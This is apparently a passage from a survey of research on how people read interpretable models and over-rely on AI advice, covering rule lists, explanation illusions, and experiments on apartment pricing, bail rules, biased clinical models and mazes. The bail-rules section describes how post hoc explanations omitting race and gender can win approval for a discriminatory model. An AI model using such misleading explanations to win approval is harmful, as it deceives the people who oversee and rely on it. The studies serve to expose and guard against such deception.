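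People can misread a learned rule by reversing it. One rule list learned from the mushroom data begins with "if the odour is foul, predict poisonous". All 2,160 foul-smelling mushrooms in the data are poisonous, so a reader who tests the rule only on those will find it right every time. But 1,756 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data don't smell foul. The rule is true of these data and becomes dangerous only when someone reverses it and concludes that a mushroom without a foul smell is safe. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which about half of the participants mostly confused a probability with its inverse in this way.

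Prior beliefs also influence which rules people notice. An analyst who thinks older drivers are safer may pick out "if the driver is over 60, predict low risk" and pass over "if the driver is over 60 and it is dark, predict high risk", although the program found both. Explicit instructions can help. In a study of how people argue, telling participants to look for evidence for and against a claim reduced one-sidedness from 50% to 27.5%.

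### The feeling of understanding

People also judge an explanation by whether they feel they understand it, and this feeling is often wrong. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named one such error the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants first rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

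People probably know fairly well whether they can apply a rule, because applying it is a procedure. Why the rule holds is usually a question about mechanisms, which people overestimate their understanding of. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts work together. Similarly, a doctor who can apply the COVID-19 tree in a few seconds may feel that its thresholds make sense without being able to explain them.

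*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion of understanding. The illusion also occurs with AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people given explanations of AI models consistently felt that they understood less once they had to apply their understanding. But in another experiment in the survey, showing people a model's inner workings improved their measured understanding without significantly changing how much they felt they understood. Readable models therefore do not always give people a false sense of understanding.

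A clear explanation may mislead readers most through what it leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people separately on what explanations of a model stated and what they left unspecified. With the kinds of explanation they found easiest, participants understood the stated content well but got the unstated content wrong. A rule list shows its conditions and predictions but usually not how many other rules fitted equally well, and a reader who finds the list clear may not notice the omission. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) calls the illusion of explanatory depth the key bias behind such misreadings and proposes combining complementary explanations to reduce them.

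J. D. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), argues that scientists and laypeople both treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, although a good explanation may not produce that feeling and a bad one may. In *Start Making Sense*, he gives the medieval theory that foul air causes disease as an example of a bad explanation that produces it.

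Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight, the tendency to think we could have predicted an outcome once we know it. Hindsight is a particular problem with learned rules because people usually see the rule first and look for reasons afterwards. The doctors in the pneumonia project, for example, soon found sensible reasons for the surprising asthma rule, but they could surely have explained the opposite pattern just as easily.

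C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that because nobody has time to investigate everything, people treat a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated enough. He calls this feeling a "thought-terminating heuristic". Anyone who can make a false system of ideas feel clear can therefore get people to stop asking questions too early. His examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical targets of bureaucracies.

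The process that produces a learned rule can have an effect similar to a manipulator's, even when no manipulator is involved. A learner that penalises length will return a short, clear rule whether or not the data contain enough information to find the right one. Nguyen offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, and people do have to stop inquiring at some point. Clarity produced by a length penalty is a poor signal to stop, though clarity may be a reasonable signal when someone has achieved it by testing an idea against difficult cases.

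### Simple explanations and long rules

The preference for longer rules seems to contradict a well-known finding that people like simple explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about Treda, an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease would explain both symptoms, and two other diseases would explain one each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

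Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases occur independently, the pair is about ten times as likely as the single disease, but 39% of participants still chose the single disease. Across all versions, participants as a group behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other:

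odds of choosing the simple explanation ≈ 4 × (probability of one disease / probability of both others)

For example, when the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, this gives odds of 4 × 1/2, or two to one, in favor of the single disease, and 67% of participants did choose it.

In the next experiment, participants saw the aliens on a screen and later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, participants who had chosen the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo argues that choosing the simple explanation distorted their estimates. If the same happens with rules, people who have accepted a wrong rule may remember the evidence as more favourable than it was.

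The two sets of results are compatible because they come from counting different things. Lombrozo counted the causes of something that had already happened. Each additional cause is another event that must have occurred, which usually makes the whole explanation less probable. A condition in a rule limits where the rule applies. If all mushrooms with brown spores are edible, then all mushrooms with brown spores and broad gills are edible too. Adding a condition therefore cannot make a rule without exceptions false, although it may make the rule less useful. A reader may also take several conditions as several pieces of evidence for one simple conclusion.

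Neither preference is fixed. When Lombrozo told participants how many aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the number themselves. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults and found that the preference for simplicity was strong when people had two independent effects to explain, modest when two causes together produced a single effect, and reversed under a third causal structure. A general claim that people prefer simple models, or complex ones, is therefore likely to be wrong for some tasks.

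### Readers who know the subject

Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose domains in which participants in the crowdsourced experiments could not know which rules were right and would have to rely on common sense. A mycologist would not need to guess whether a rule about a mushroom's broad gills was right, and the researchers list the lack of experts as a limitation.

The few studies of people who know the subject suggest that they too can find short rules unconvincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite work by Kononenko (1993), in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that listed every feature with its weight for or against the diagnosis. Medical experts also found rules about heart disease more plausible when Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) added "supporting factors", which were features that differed between the groups but were not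 needed for the prediction. In an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), 100 students rated larger models as more understandable for labour contracts, a subject they were expected to know about, but smaller models as more understandable for contact lenses, a subject they were not expected to know about.

Experts may have good reasons for wanting more detail. A doctor can compare ten features with what she knows about a patient but can do little with two. Prior knowledge also lets experts reject some bad rules and makes them more willing to accept rules that agree with established relationships, such as a risk that rises steadily with age. But such agreement tests whether a rule is justifiable, and the COVID-19 tree also passed that test. The supporting factors made rules more convincing without changing their predictions, so experts may trust a rule more even though it is no more accurate.

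Experts have these biases too. Kliegr and colleagues note that researchers have found the conjunction fallacy in experts and people with statistical training, and neglect of sample size in psychologists who knew statistics. *Understanding, fast and shallow* says that experts are also prone to the illusion of explanatory depth. Still, knowledge seems to help somewhat. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

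Researchers still disagree about whether scientists suffer from such illusions in their own fields. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easy access to answers from search engines and AI will make the illusions worse, because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Heck (2026) replies in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who treat their explanations as provisional and try to refute them know this. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data. For a learned rule, researchers could write down, before any new cases arrive, how many errors would be enough to reject it.

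## Whether readers of a model catch its mistakes

Being able to read a model might help a person predict its output for a new case, learn from it how to do the task alone, or notice when it is wrong. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A nurse on the ward with the yellow wristbands could memorise the wristband rule in seconds and predict its output for any patient, yet fail to notice that wristbands had come to mean the first lunch sitting.

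### Predicting a model's output

Prediction is the easiest of these abilities to measure, because the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used it in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* to find out what makes rule sets slow to read. Their rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to work out the output for one alien, check whether a suggested output agreed with the rules, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the output.

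The researchers varied how long the rule set was, how often the relevant conditions appeared in it, and how many intermediate concepts it used, each standing for a combination of simpler conditions. Intermediate concepts slowed readers most, by around 20 seconds in all. Longer rule sets added around ten seconds, and repeated conditions added only a few, too little to distinguish from chance.

Participants took longer when an intermediate concept was given a name than when the same combination was written out inside each rule, by about 8 seconds with the meal rules and 13 seconds with the medicine rules. A condition such as "risk group 7" therefore shortens a rule but may make it slower to apply. This may not hold for familiar names. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Schmid and others in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made logic programs quicker to apply.

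None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. But the participants were unusually capable. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Many people may be unable to apply even a short rule set without training.

The form of the model matters too. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision trees with weights, the numbers by which a linear model multiplies each feature before adding up the results. The 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The tree or the weights were a post hoc explanation of the network and agreed with it on 90% of the cases. Participants could sometimes see the explanation and sometimes had to rely on memory.

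People who learned the tree predicted the network's output correctly for 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines with the tree in view, and for 63.9% of each from memory. Guessing would have given 50%. People who learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. Neither form was better overall. People did better with trees for mushrooms when they could see the tree or weights (78.7% against 65.6%), and better with weights for wine when they relied on memory (72.3% against 63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues say this is partly because the relation between features and outcome was closer to a straight line for wine.

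Even a tree in plain view did not guarantee that people applied it correctly. Let *q* be the share of cases in which a participant gave the tree's answer. If that share was the same whether or not the tree agreed with the network, then

accuracy = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

An accuracy of 78.7% gives a *q* of about 86%, and 74.8% gives 81%. Participants therefore seem to have departed from the tree in roughly one case in six, although it had only two or three levels of questions. They may sometimes have done so deliberately, because they saw the network's real output after each attempt and could have learned that the tree was sometimes wrong.

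People found it harder to change a prediction than to make one. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to alter one feature of a wine so that the network would classify it differently, they succeeded in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with a tree. Participants with trees made smaller changes, perhaps just enough to cross a threshold they remembered. But the tree's thresholds differed from the network's, so a small change often failed. A tree that makes the predictions itself would not have this mismatch.

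### Learning from correct rules

In the 1980s, the machine-learning researcher Donald Michie proposed testing whether a learning system can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better at the task than people who have only studied examples. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, credit Muggleton and colleagues (2018) with the first demonstration that a system could pass. In that experiment, people became better at classifying new cases after seeing a logic program that a system had learned from examples.

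Ai and colleagues then tested whether learned rules could also do harm, using the noughts and crosses program that counts pairs. They first tried the ordinary game with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, but found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed. So the researchers disguised the game as the "Island Game", which has the same structure but which few people recognise as noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource.

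Participants chose moves in 15 positions before training and 15 afterwards. During training, everyone saw nine pairs of moves and learned which move in each pair was right. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had translated from the learned rules. The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

The explanations had a different effect for each length of win:

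- For positions that a player could win in one move, they made no significant difference.
- For two-move wins, people who had received explanations did better than those who had not (p = 0.028, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect).
- For three-move wins, the performance of people who had received explanations fell (p = 0.005).

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Because there are three kinds of position to compare, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the result for three-move wins meets that threshold.

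The rules were right, so the harm came from their difficulty. For a two-move win, a player only has to count the pairs that a move would leave. For a three-move win, the player has to create exactly one pair, imagine the position after the opponent blocks it, and then look for a move that satisfies the two-move rule. Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned only part of the three-move rule. Someone who remembers to make a pair but forgets the rest may play worse than someone who simply thinks ahead.

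They propose two limits on useful rules, which together form what they call a "cognitive window". The first concerns how much a person can learn. Suppose the learner builds each clause from one of *m* templates, each with at most *j* conditions, and has *p* predicates to put into them. The number of possible programs with *n* clauses is then at most

mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

In the game, *m* was 4, *p* was 2 and *j* was 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. There are about a thousand programs with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven, which is the length of the three-move rule written out in full. Ai and colleagues conjecture that a rule does harm when there are more possible programs than its readers can search.

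The second limit concerns the effort of applying a rule, estimated by counting the symbols a person would have to keep track of. A rule that takes as much effort as solving the problem from the basic rules of the game should not help. That would explain why the explanations did not help with one-move wins, which anyone can find by looking for a move that completes a line.

Both limits are plausible, but this experiment is a weak test of the first. Ai and colleagues used the same participants' written descriptions of their strategies to estimate how many clauses people could learn. The online workers could usually describe no more than two clauses and a group of students no more than four, so the seven-clause rule was bound to exceed the limit. A stronger test would set the limit in advance and use it to predict which new rules will do harm.

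A later study by Ai, Langer and colleagues gives some independent support to the idea that difficulty is what matters. In it, people without programming experience learned to sort objects by weight. Those who first learned the simpler task of merging two sorted groups later sorted better than those who learned the tasks in the opposite order. Both groups learned the same content, but starting with merging left less to work out at each step.

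All these experiments taught people correct rules. The same method could teach wrong rules just as well, and a short wrong rule might be easier to learn than a long correct one.

### An overpriced apartment

People can pick up a model's faults along with its strengths, so it matters whether they notice the faults. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while the other added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway.

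Some participants saw an open model, with its weights displayed, while others saw a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers built the two versions to give the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any differences in people's behaviour on those apartments had to come from how the model looked.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more in the test. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Another group had no model. The table shows average results for the ten ordinary test apartments. Apartments in that market cost $1.2 million on average.

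| Model | Error in guessing its prediction | Distance between own estimate and its prediction | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Open, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | – | – | $331,000 |

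The open model with two features was by far the easiest to predict, while the one with eight was harder to predict than even the black boxes. Displaying the weights therefore helped only when there were few of them.

People found the open two-feature model easier to predict, but they did not follow it more closely. Their estimates were about as far from its estimates as from those of the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because it priced ordinary apartments better than they did. Still, they said they were more confident in the open two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

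The last apartment in the test had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, so it set the price far too high. People given a black-box model estimated about $1.31 million on average, and people shown its weights estimated about $1.43 million (p = 0.003). Seeing the weights therefore made people correct the mistake by about $125,000 less, the opposite of what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected.

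The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no real price to compare with the estimates. Results for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms support the same conclusion. People with an open model gave estimates further from its actual price than people with a black box did (p < 0.001), and people with no model came closest. A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were much the same.

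The third experiment changed the procedure. Its 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved by

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, people followed the open two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box. But this time, those who saw the open model were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

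Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. In the first two experiments, people may have stuck too close to their own guess about the model's prediction, and those who could guess it well started from a higher number. The weights on the screen may also have overloaded people with information and distracted them from the strange combination of bathrooms and floor area. In the third experiment, people looked at each apartment before any weights appeared.

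The fourth experiment tested the second explanation on 800 people. It left out the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Some participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual apartments. The table gives participants' average estimates, with an even smaller apartment added. Lower estimates are better because the model overpriced both apartments.

| Apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms | Message | Open model | Black box |
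|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | no | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet | yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | no | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people again corrected fewer mistakes with the open model than with the black box, so their guesses about the model cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, people corrected the mistakes more whichever model they used, and the remaining differences between the open model and the black box were not significant.

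This fits the idea of information overload but does not prove it. Two weights are not much information, and someone who sees exactly how $350,000 per bathroom adds up to the total may instead take the calculation as a reason to accept the price. A message about unusual apartments would help in that case too. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or thought about, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

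The open weights did help the researchers find the fault. They designed the strange apartments after seeing from the weights that the model valued extra bathrooms unreasonably highly. Like the doctors in the pneumonia project, they were examining the model itself, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments. Readability may be much more useful for examining a model than for pricing apartments with its help.

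### Flaws planted in the data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six of them had a generalised additive model, a simpler relative of the GA2M used for pneumonia, whose curves they could read directly. The other five had an opaque model with SHAP, a post hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

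The researchers had tampered with the data. For instance, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. Because they changed only high earners' ages, being 38 became a strong sign of a high income and appeared as a spike in the age chart. Participants then answered questions that directed them to each problem.

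| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Spike at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The scoring counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, yet seven of the 11 participants missed the spike at 38 when answering a question about age and income. One participant saw it but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Nearly everyone recognised the problem with the old data, but the question asked directly whether a model from 1994 would still work.

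On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In the pneumonia project, by contrast, researchers found faults in the records after noticing a strange curve for heart rate. Caruana worked on that project and is also an author of this study, so the difference probably has less to do with the kind of model than with how much its readers know about it and how hard they look.

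Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the readable model instead of SHAP. But they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicion or to oppose using the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model's readiness highly.

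People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts somewhat more accurately and gave lower ratings for readiness. But at most 5.6% of participants could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant, so many of those who missed a flaw may never have understood the evidence for it.

A rule list would avoid this difficulty because the same flaw could appear in it as a line of plain text, "if age is 38, predict high income", which anyone can understand and many people might find odd. An obvious experiment would be to plant such a condition in a rule list or decision tree, ask people to use the model, and count how many object, but none of these researchers did that. Lage and colleagues leave finding errors to future work. Bin Rawshan and colleagues labelled the mushrooms "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of edible and poisonous, so participants could not use what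 they knew about mushrooms to question a prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that decision trees and rule lists may give different results from their linear models. A condition as odd as "age is 38" would also be an easy test, since nothing in the wristband rule or the COVID-19 tree looks so strange.

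## When explanations lead people to follow wrong advice

An explanation can make people more likely to accept a mistake, as the displayed weights did with the overpriced apartment. Researchers have looked for this effect with many kinds of explanation, including rules, highlighted words, and arguments written by language models. Their results differ, partly because they measure reliance in different ways.

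### How researchers measure overreliance

The most direct measure of overreliance is the share of a model's wrong answers that people accept. If a model is wrong about 20 cases and a person agrees with it in 11 of them, the rate is 55%. This rate is easy to calculate, but it includes mistakes the person would have made without the model. It also depends on the number of possible answers. Someone guessing at random agrees with about half of the wrong answers when there are two options, and about a quarter when there are four.

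Researchers can instead ask people to answer alone first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Suppose the person in this example had already made the same mistake as the model in 8 of the 20 cases. In the other 12, the person was right at first but switched to the model's wrong answer 3 times. The person ended up agreeing with 11 of the model's 20 mistakes (55%), but the advice changed only 3 of the 12 initially right answers (25%).

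Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. About half of the experiments used it to calculate two scores. Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that people keep despite wrong advice, here 9 out of 12. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong answers that people correct after right advice. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

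The two-step procedure may change the behaviour it measures, because people have already thought about the case when they see the advice. In the apartment experiments, the open model no longer did extra harm once people had to estimate the price before seeing its advice. Experiments of this kind may therefore underestimate how much people over-rely on advice when they see it first.

Many researchers also ask people how much they trust the system. Stated trust can differ from both behavioural measures, and Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how often participants use an AI system's predictions with how willing they say they are to rely on it. The behavioural measures are harder to apply to language models. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that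 these models hold conversations and produce long texts, so there may be no single answer for a person to accept or reject.

### Irrelevant facts about a discriminatory rule

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether true but irrelevant information can win support for a bad model. "Trust junk" means material that increases trust in a model without helping anyone to judge it. Their model predicted whether American law graduates would pass the bar exam, which they need to practise law. It used only race and gender:

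```
if the candidate is a Black man, predict fail
else predict pass
```

This rule was right for 93.7% of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right for 94.8%. The two predictions differ only for Black men, so more than half of the people the rule predicted would fail must have passed.

Participants never saw the rule. They saw the profiles of eight candidates with the prediction of an "AI system" for each, and judged whether each candidate would pass. The analysis covered 83 people in three randomly assigned groups:

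- The first group (28 people) saw the profile, the prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the system.
- The second group (27 people) also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The third group (28 people) saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

All the information was correct, but Correll and colleagues chose it to mislead. They gave the model's accuracy without the 94.8% that would have put it in context. The charts covered every feature in the data, which suggested that the model used them all. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so a Black man who had passed appeared as a pass even though the model would have predicted he would fail.

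People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups combined. Their overreliance rate was 89.3%, compared with 75.3%. Their trust ratings averaged 25.3 points, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information, and they were more satisfied with the explanation than either other group.

The result for overreliance is probably less reliable than the result for agreement. On average, participants agreed with the model on 5.9 of the eight candidates and judged 5.3 correctly. People who agree with the model are right only when the model is right, so the difference of about 0.6 equals the number of model errors they accepted minus the number they rejected. If they accepted about 80% of the model's errors, as the reported rates suggest, the model must have been wrong on only one of the eight candidates, and each person's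 overreliance score would depend on a single judgment.

Opinions about fairness changed less than behaviour did. The group with the least information rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 out of 7, while the other two groups rated it at 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of its gender bias, overall bias or ethics. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the least-informed group mentioned possible unfairness related to race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. One participant wrote that the model was fair because "it has no racial or gender bias".

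Nobody fully identified the rule, and only three people came close. This is weak evidence about how people respond to a rule they can read, because eight predictions, each with a long list of facts about the candidate, fit many possible rules. Anyone who saw the two lines of the actual rule would know at once that it used race and gender. The experiment shows how people can come to support a model when they receive a lot of information about it but never see the model itself.

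### Rules that left out race and gender

In an earlier experiment, participants did read rules, and some saw the model's real ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students first said which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and they objected most to race and gender.

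The researchers then built a model of nested if-then rules that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two features that the students wanted most. It predicted correctly for 83% of held-out defendants. They also generated three other rule sets that imitated the model's predictions but differed in which of these features they mentioned. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

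| Rules the student saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so 9.1% is one person, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The students' written reasons also show that most decided based on whether the rules mentioned race and gender.

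Rules without race can imitate a model that uses race because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani describe an extreme case in which two features always have the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation uses the other, their predictions always match, so testing how well they match can't reveal that the explanation names the wrong feature.

Nearly everyone in the experiment who read the real rules rejected them, which is good news about readable models. But people could also read and apply the rules in each imitation. If a court replaced the original model with the imitation that the students liked best, about 98% of similar defendants would get the same prediction. Most of the racial pattern in the predictions would probably remain, even though the rules would no longer mention race. A reader who checks a rule only for forbidden words may therefore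 approve a model that treats people almost exactly as the rejected one did.

The students answered a single question about deployment and did not use the model to judge any cases, so the experiment measured stated trust, not overreliance. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including ones that showed its predictions by race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model.

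### Explanations for right and wrong advice

By 2020, many experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in the studies it examined, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have improved their results, and the results would have been better still if the AI had decided alone.

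They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, a task on which the AI was right about 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), of which the AI got 65% right. Everyone who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for each review and a short argument written by a person for each LSAT question.

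On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answers and confidence, their accuracy rose to 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw explanations, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed these mistakes and started to ignore the AI.

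The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which supported the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can find the right answer without it. Participants still liked these explanations. When a person had selected the highlighted words, 70% of those judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. For LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. A developer who relied on these ratings would think the explanations had worked.

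### Clinicians and a biased model

A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether professional knowledge protects people from a biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. For each patient with respiratory failure, they read the records, looked at a chest X-ray and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

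Some advice came from an ordinary model and some from models the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. For the age-based model, the heatmap marked the bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs.

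Without advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the advice changed that figure.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about two points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from about three points worse to seven points better). The experiment so cannot rule out a modest benefit, but even a seven-point gain would not have made up for the accuracy lost to the biased advice.

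Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem, because the heatmaps marked areas unrelated to the illness. But a heatmap shows only which areas a model used. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to know that bones reveal age and guess that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. The fault would have been explicit in the rule "if the patient is 80 or older, predict pneumonia", and more clinicians might have objected to it, but the experiment did not test this.

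Heatmaps may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, which was not a significant further improvement.

### When checking is easy

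Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI when checking its advice doesn't seem worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, many people will accept the advice without checking. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

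They tested this idea by giving 731 people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with about 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

In the first experiment, highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits than those who saw only the AI's answer. Following a highlighted route through a maze that size is much quicker than solving the maze.

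In the second experiment, some people received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who received no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the line, but finding the mistake with them took much more work.

The third experiment made the mistake obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, and software that can detect the illegal move in order to colour the line could also reject the answer itself. Still, the result counts against the idea that people defer to an AI whatever they see.

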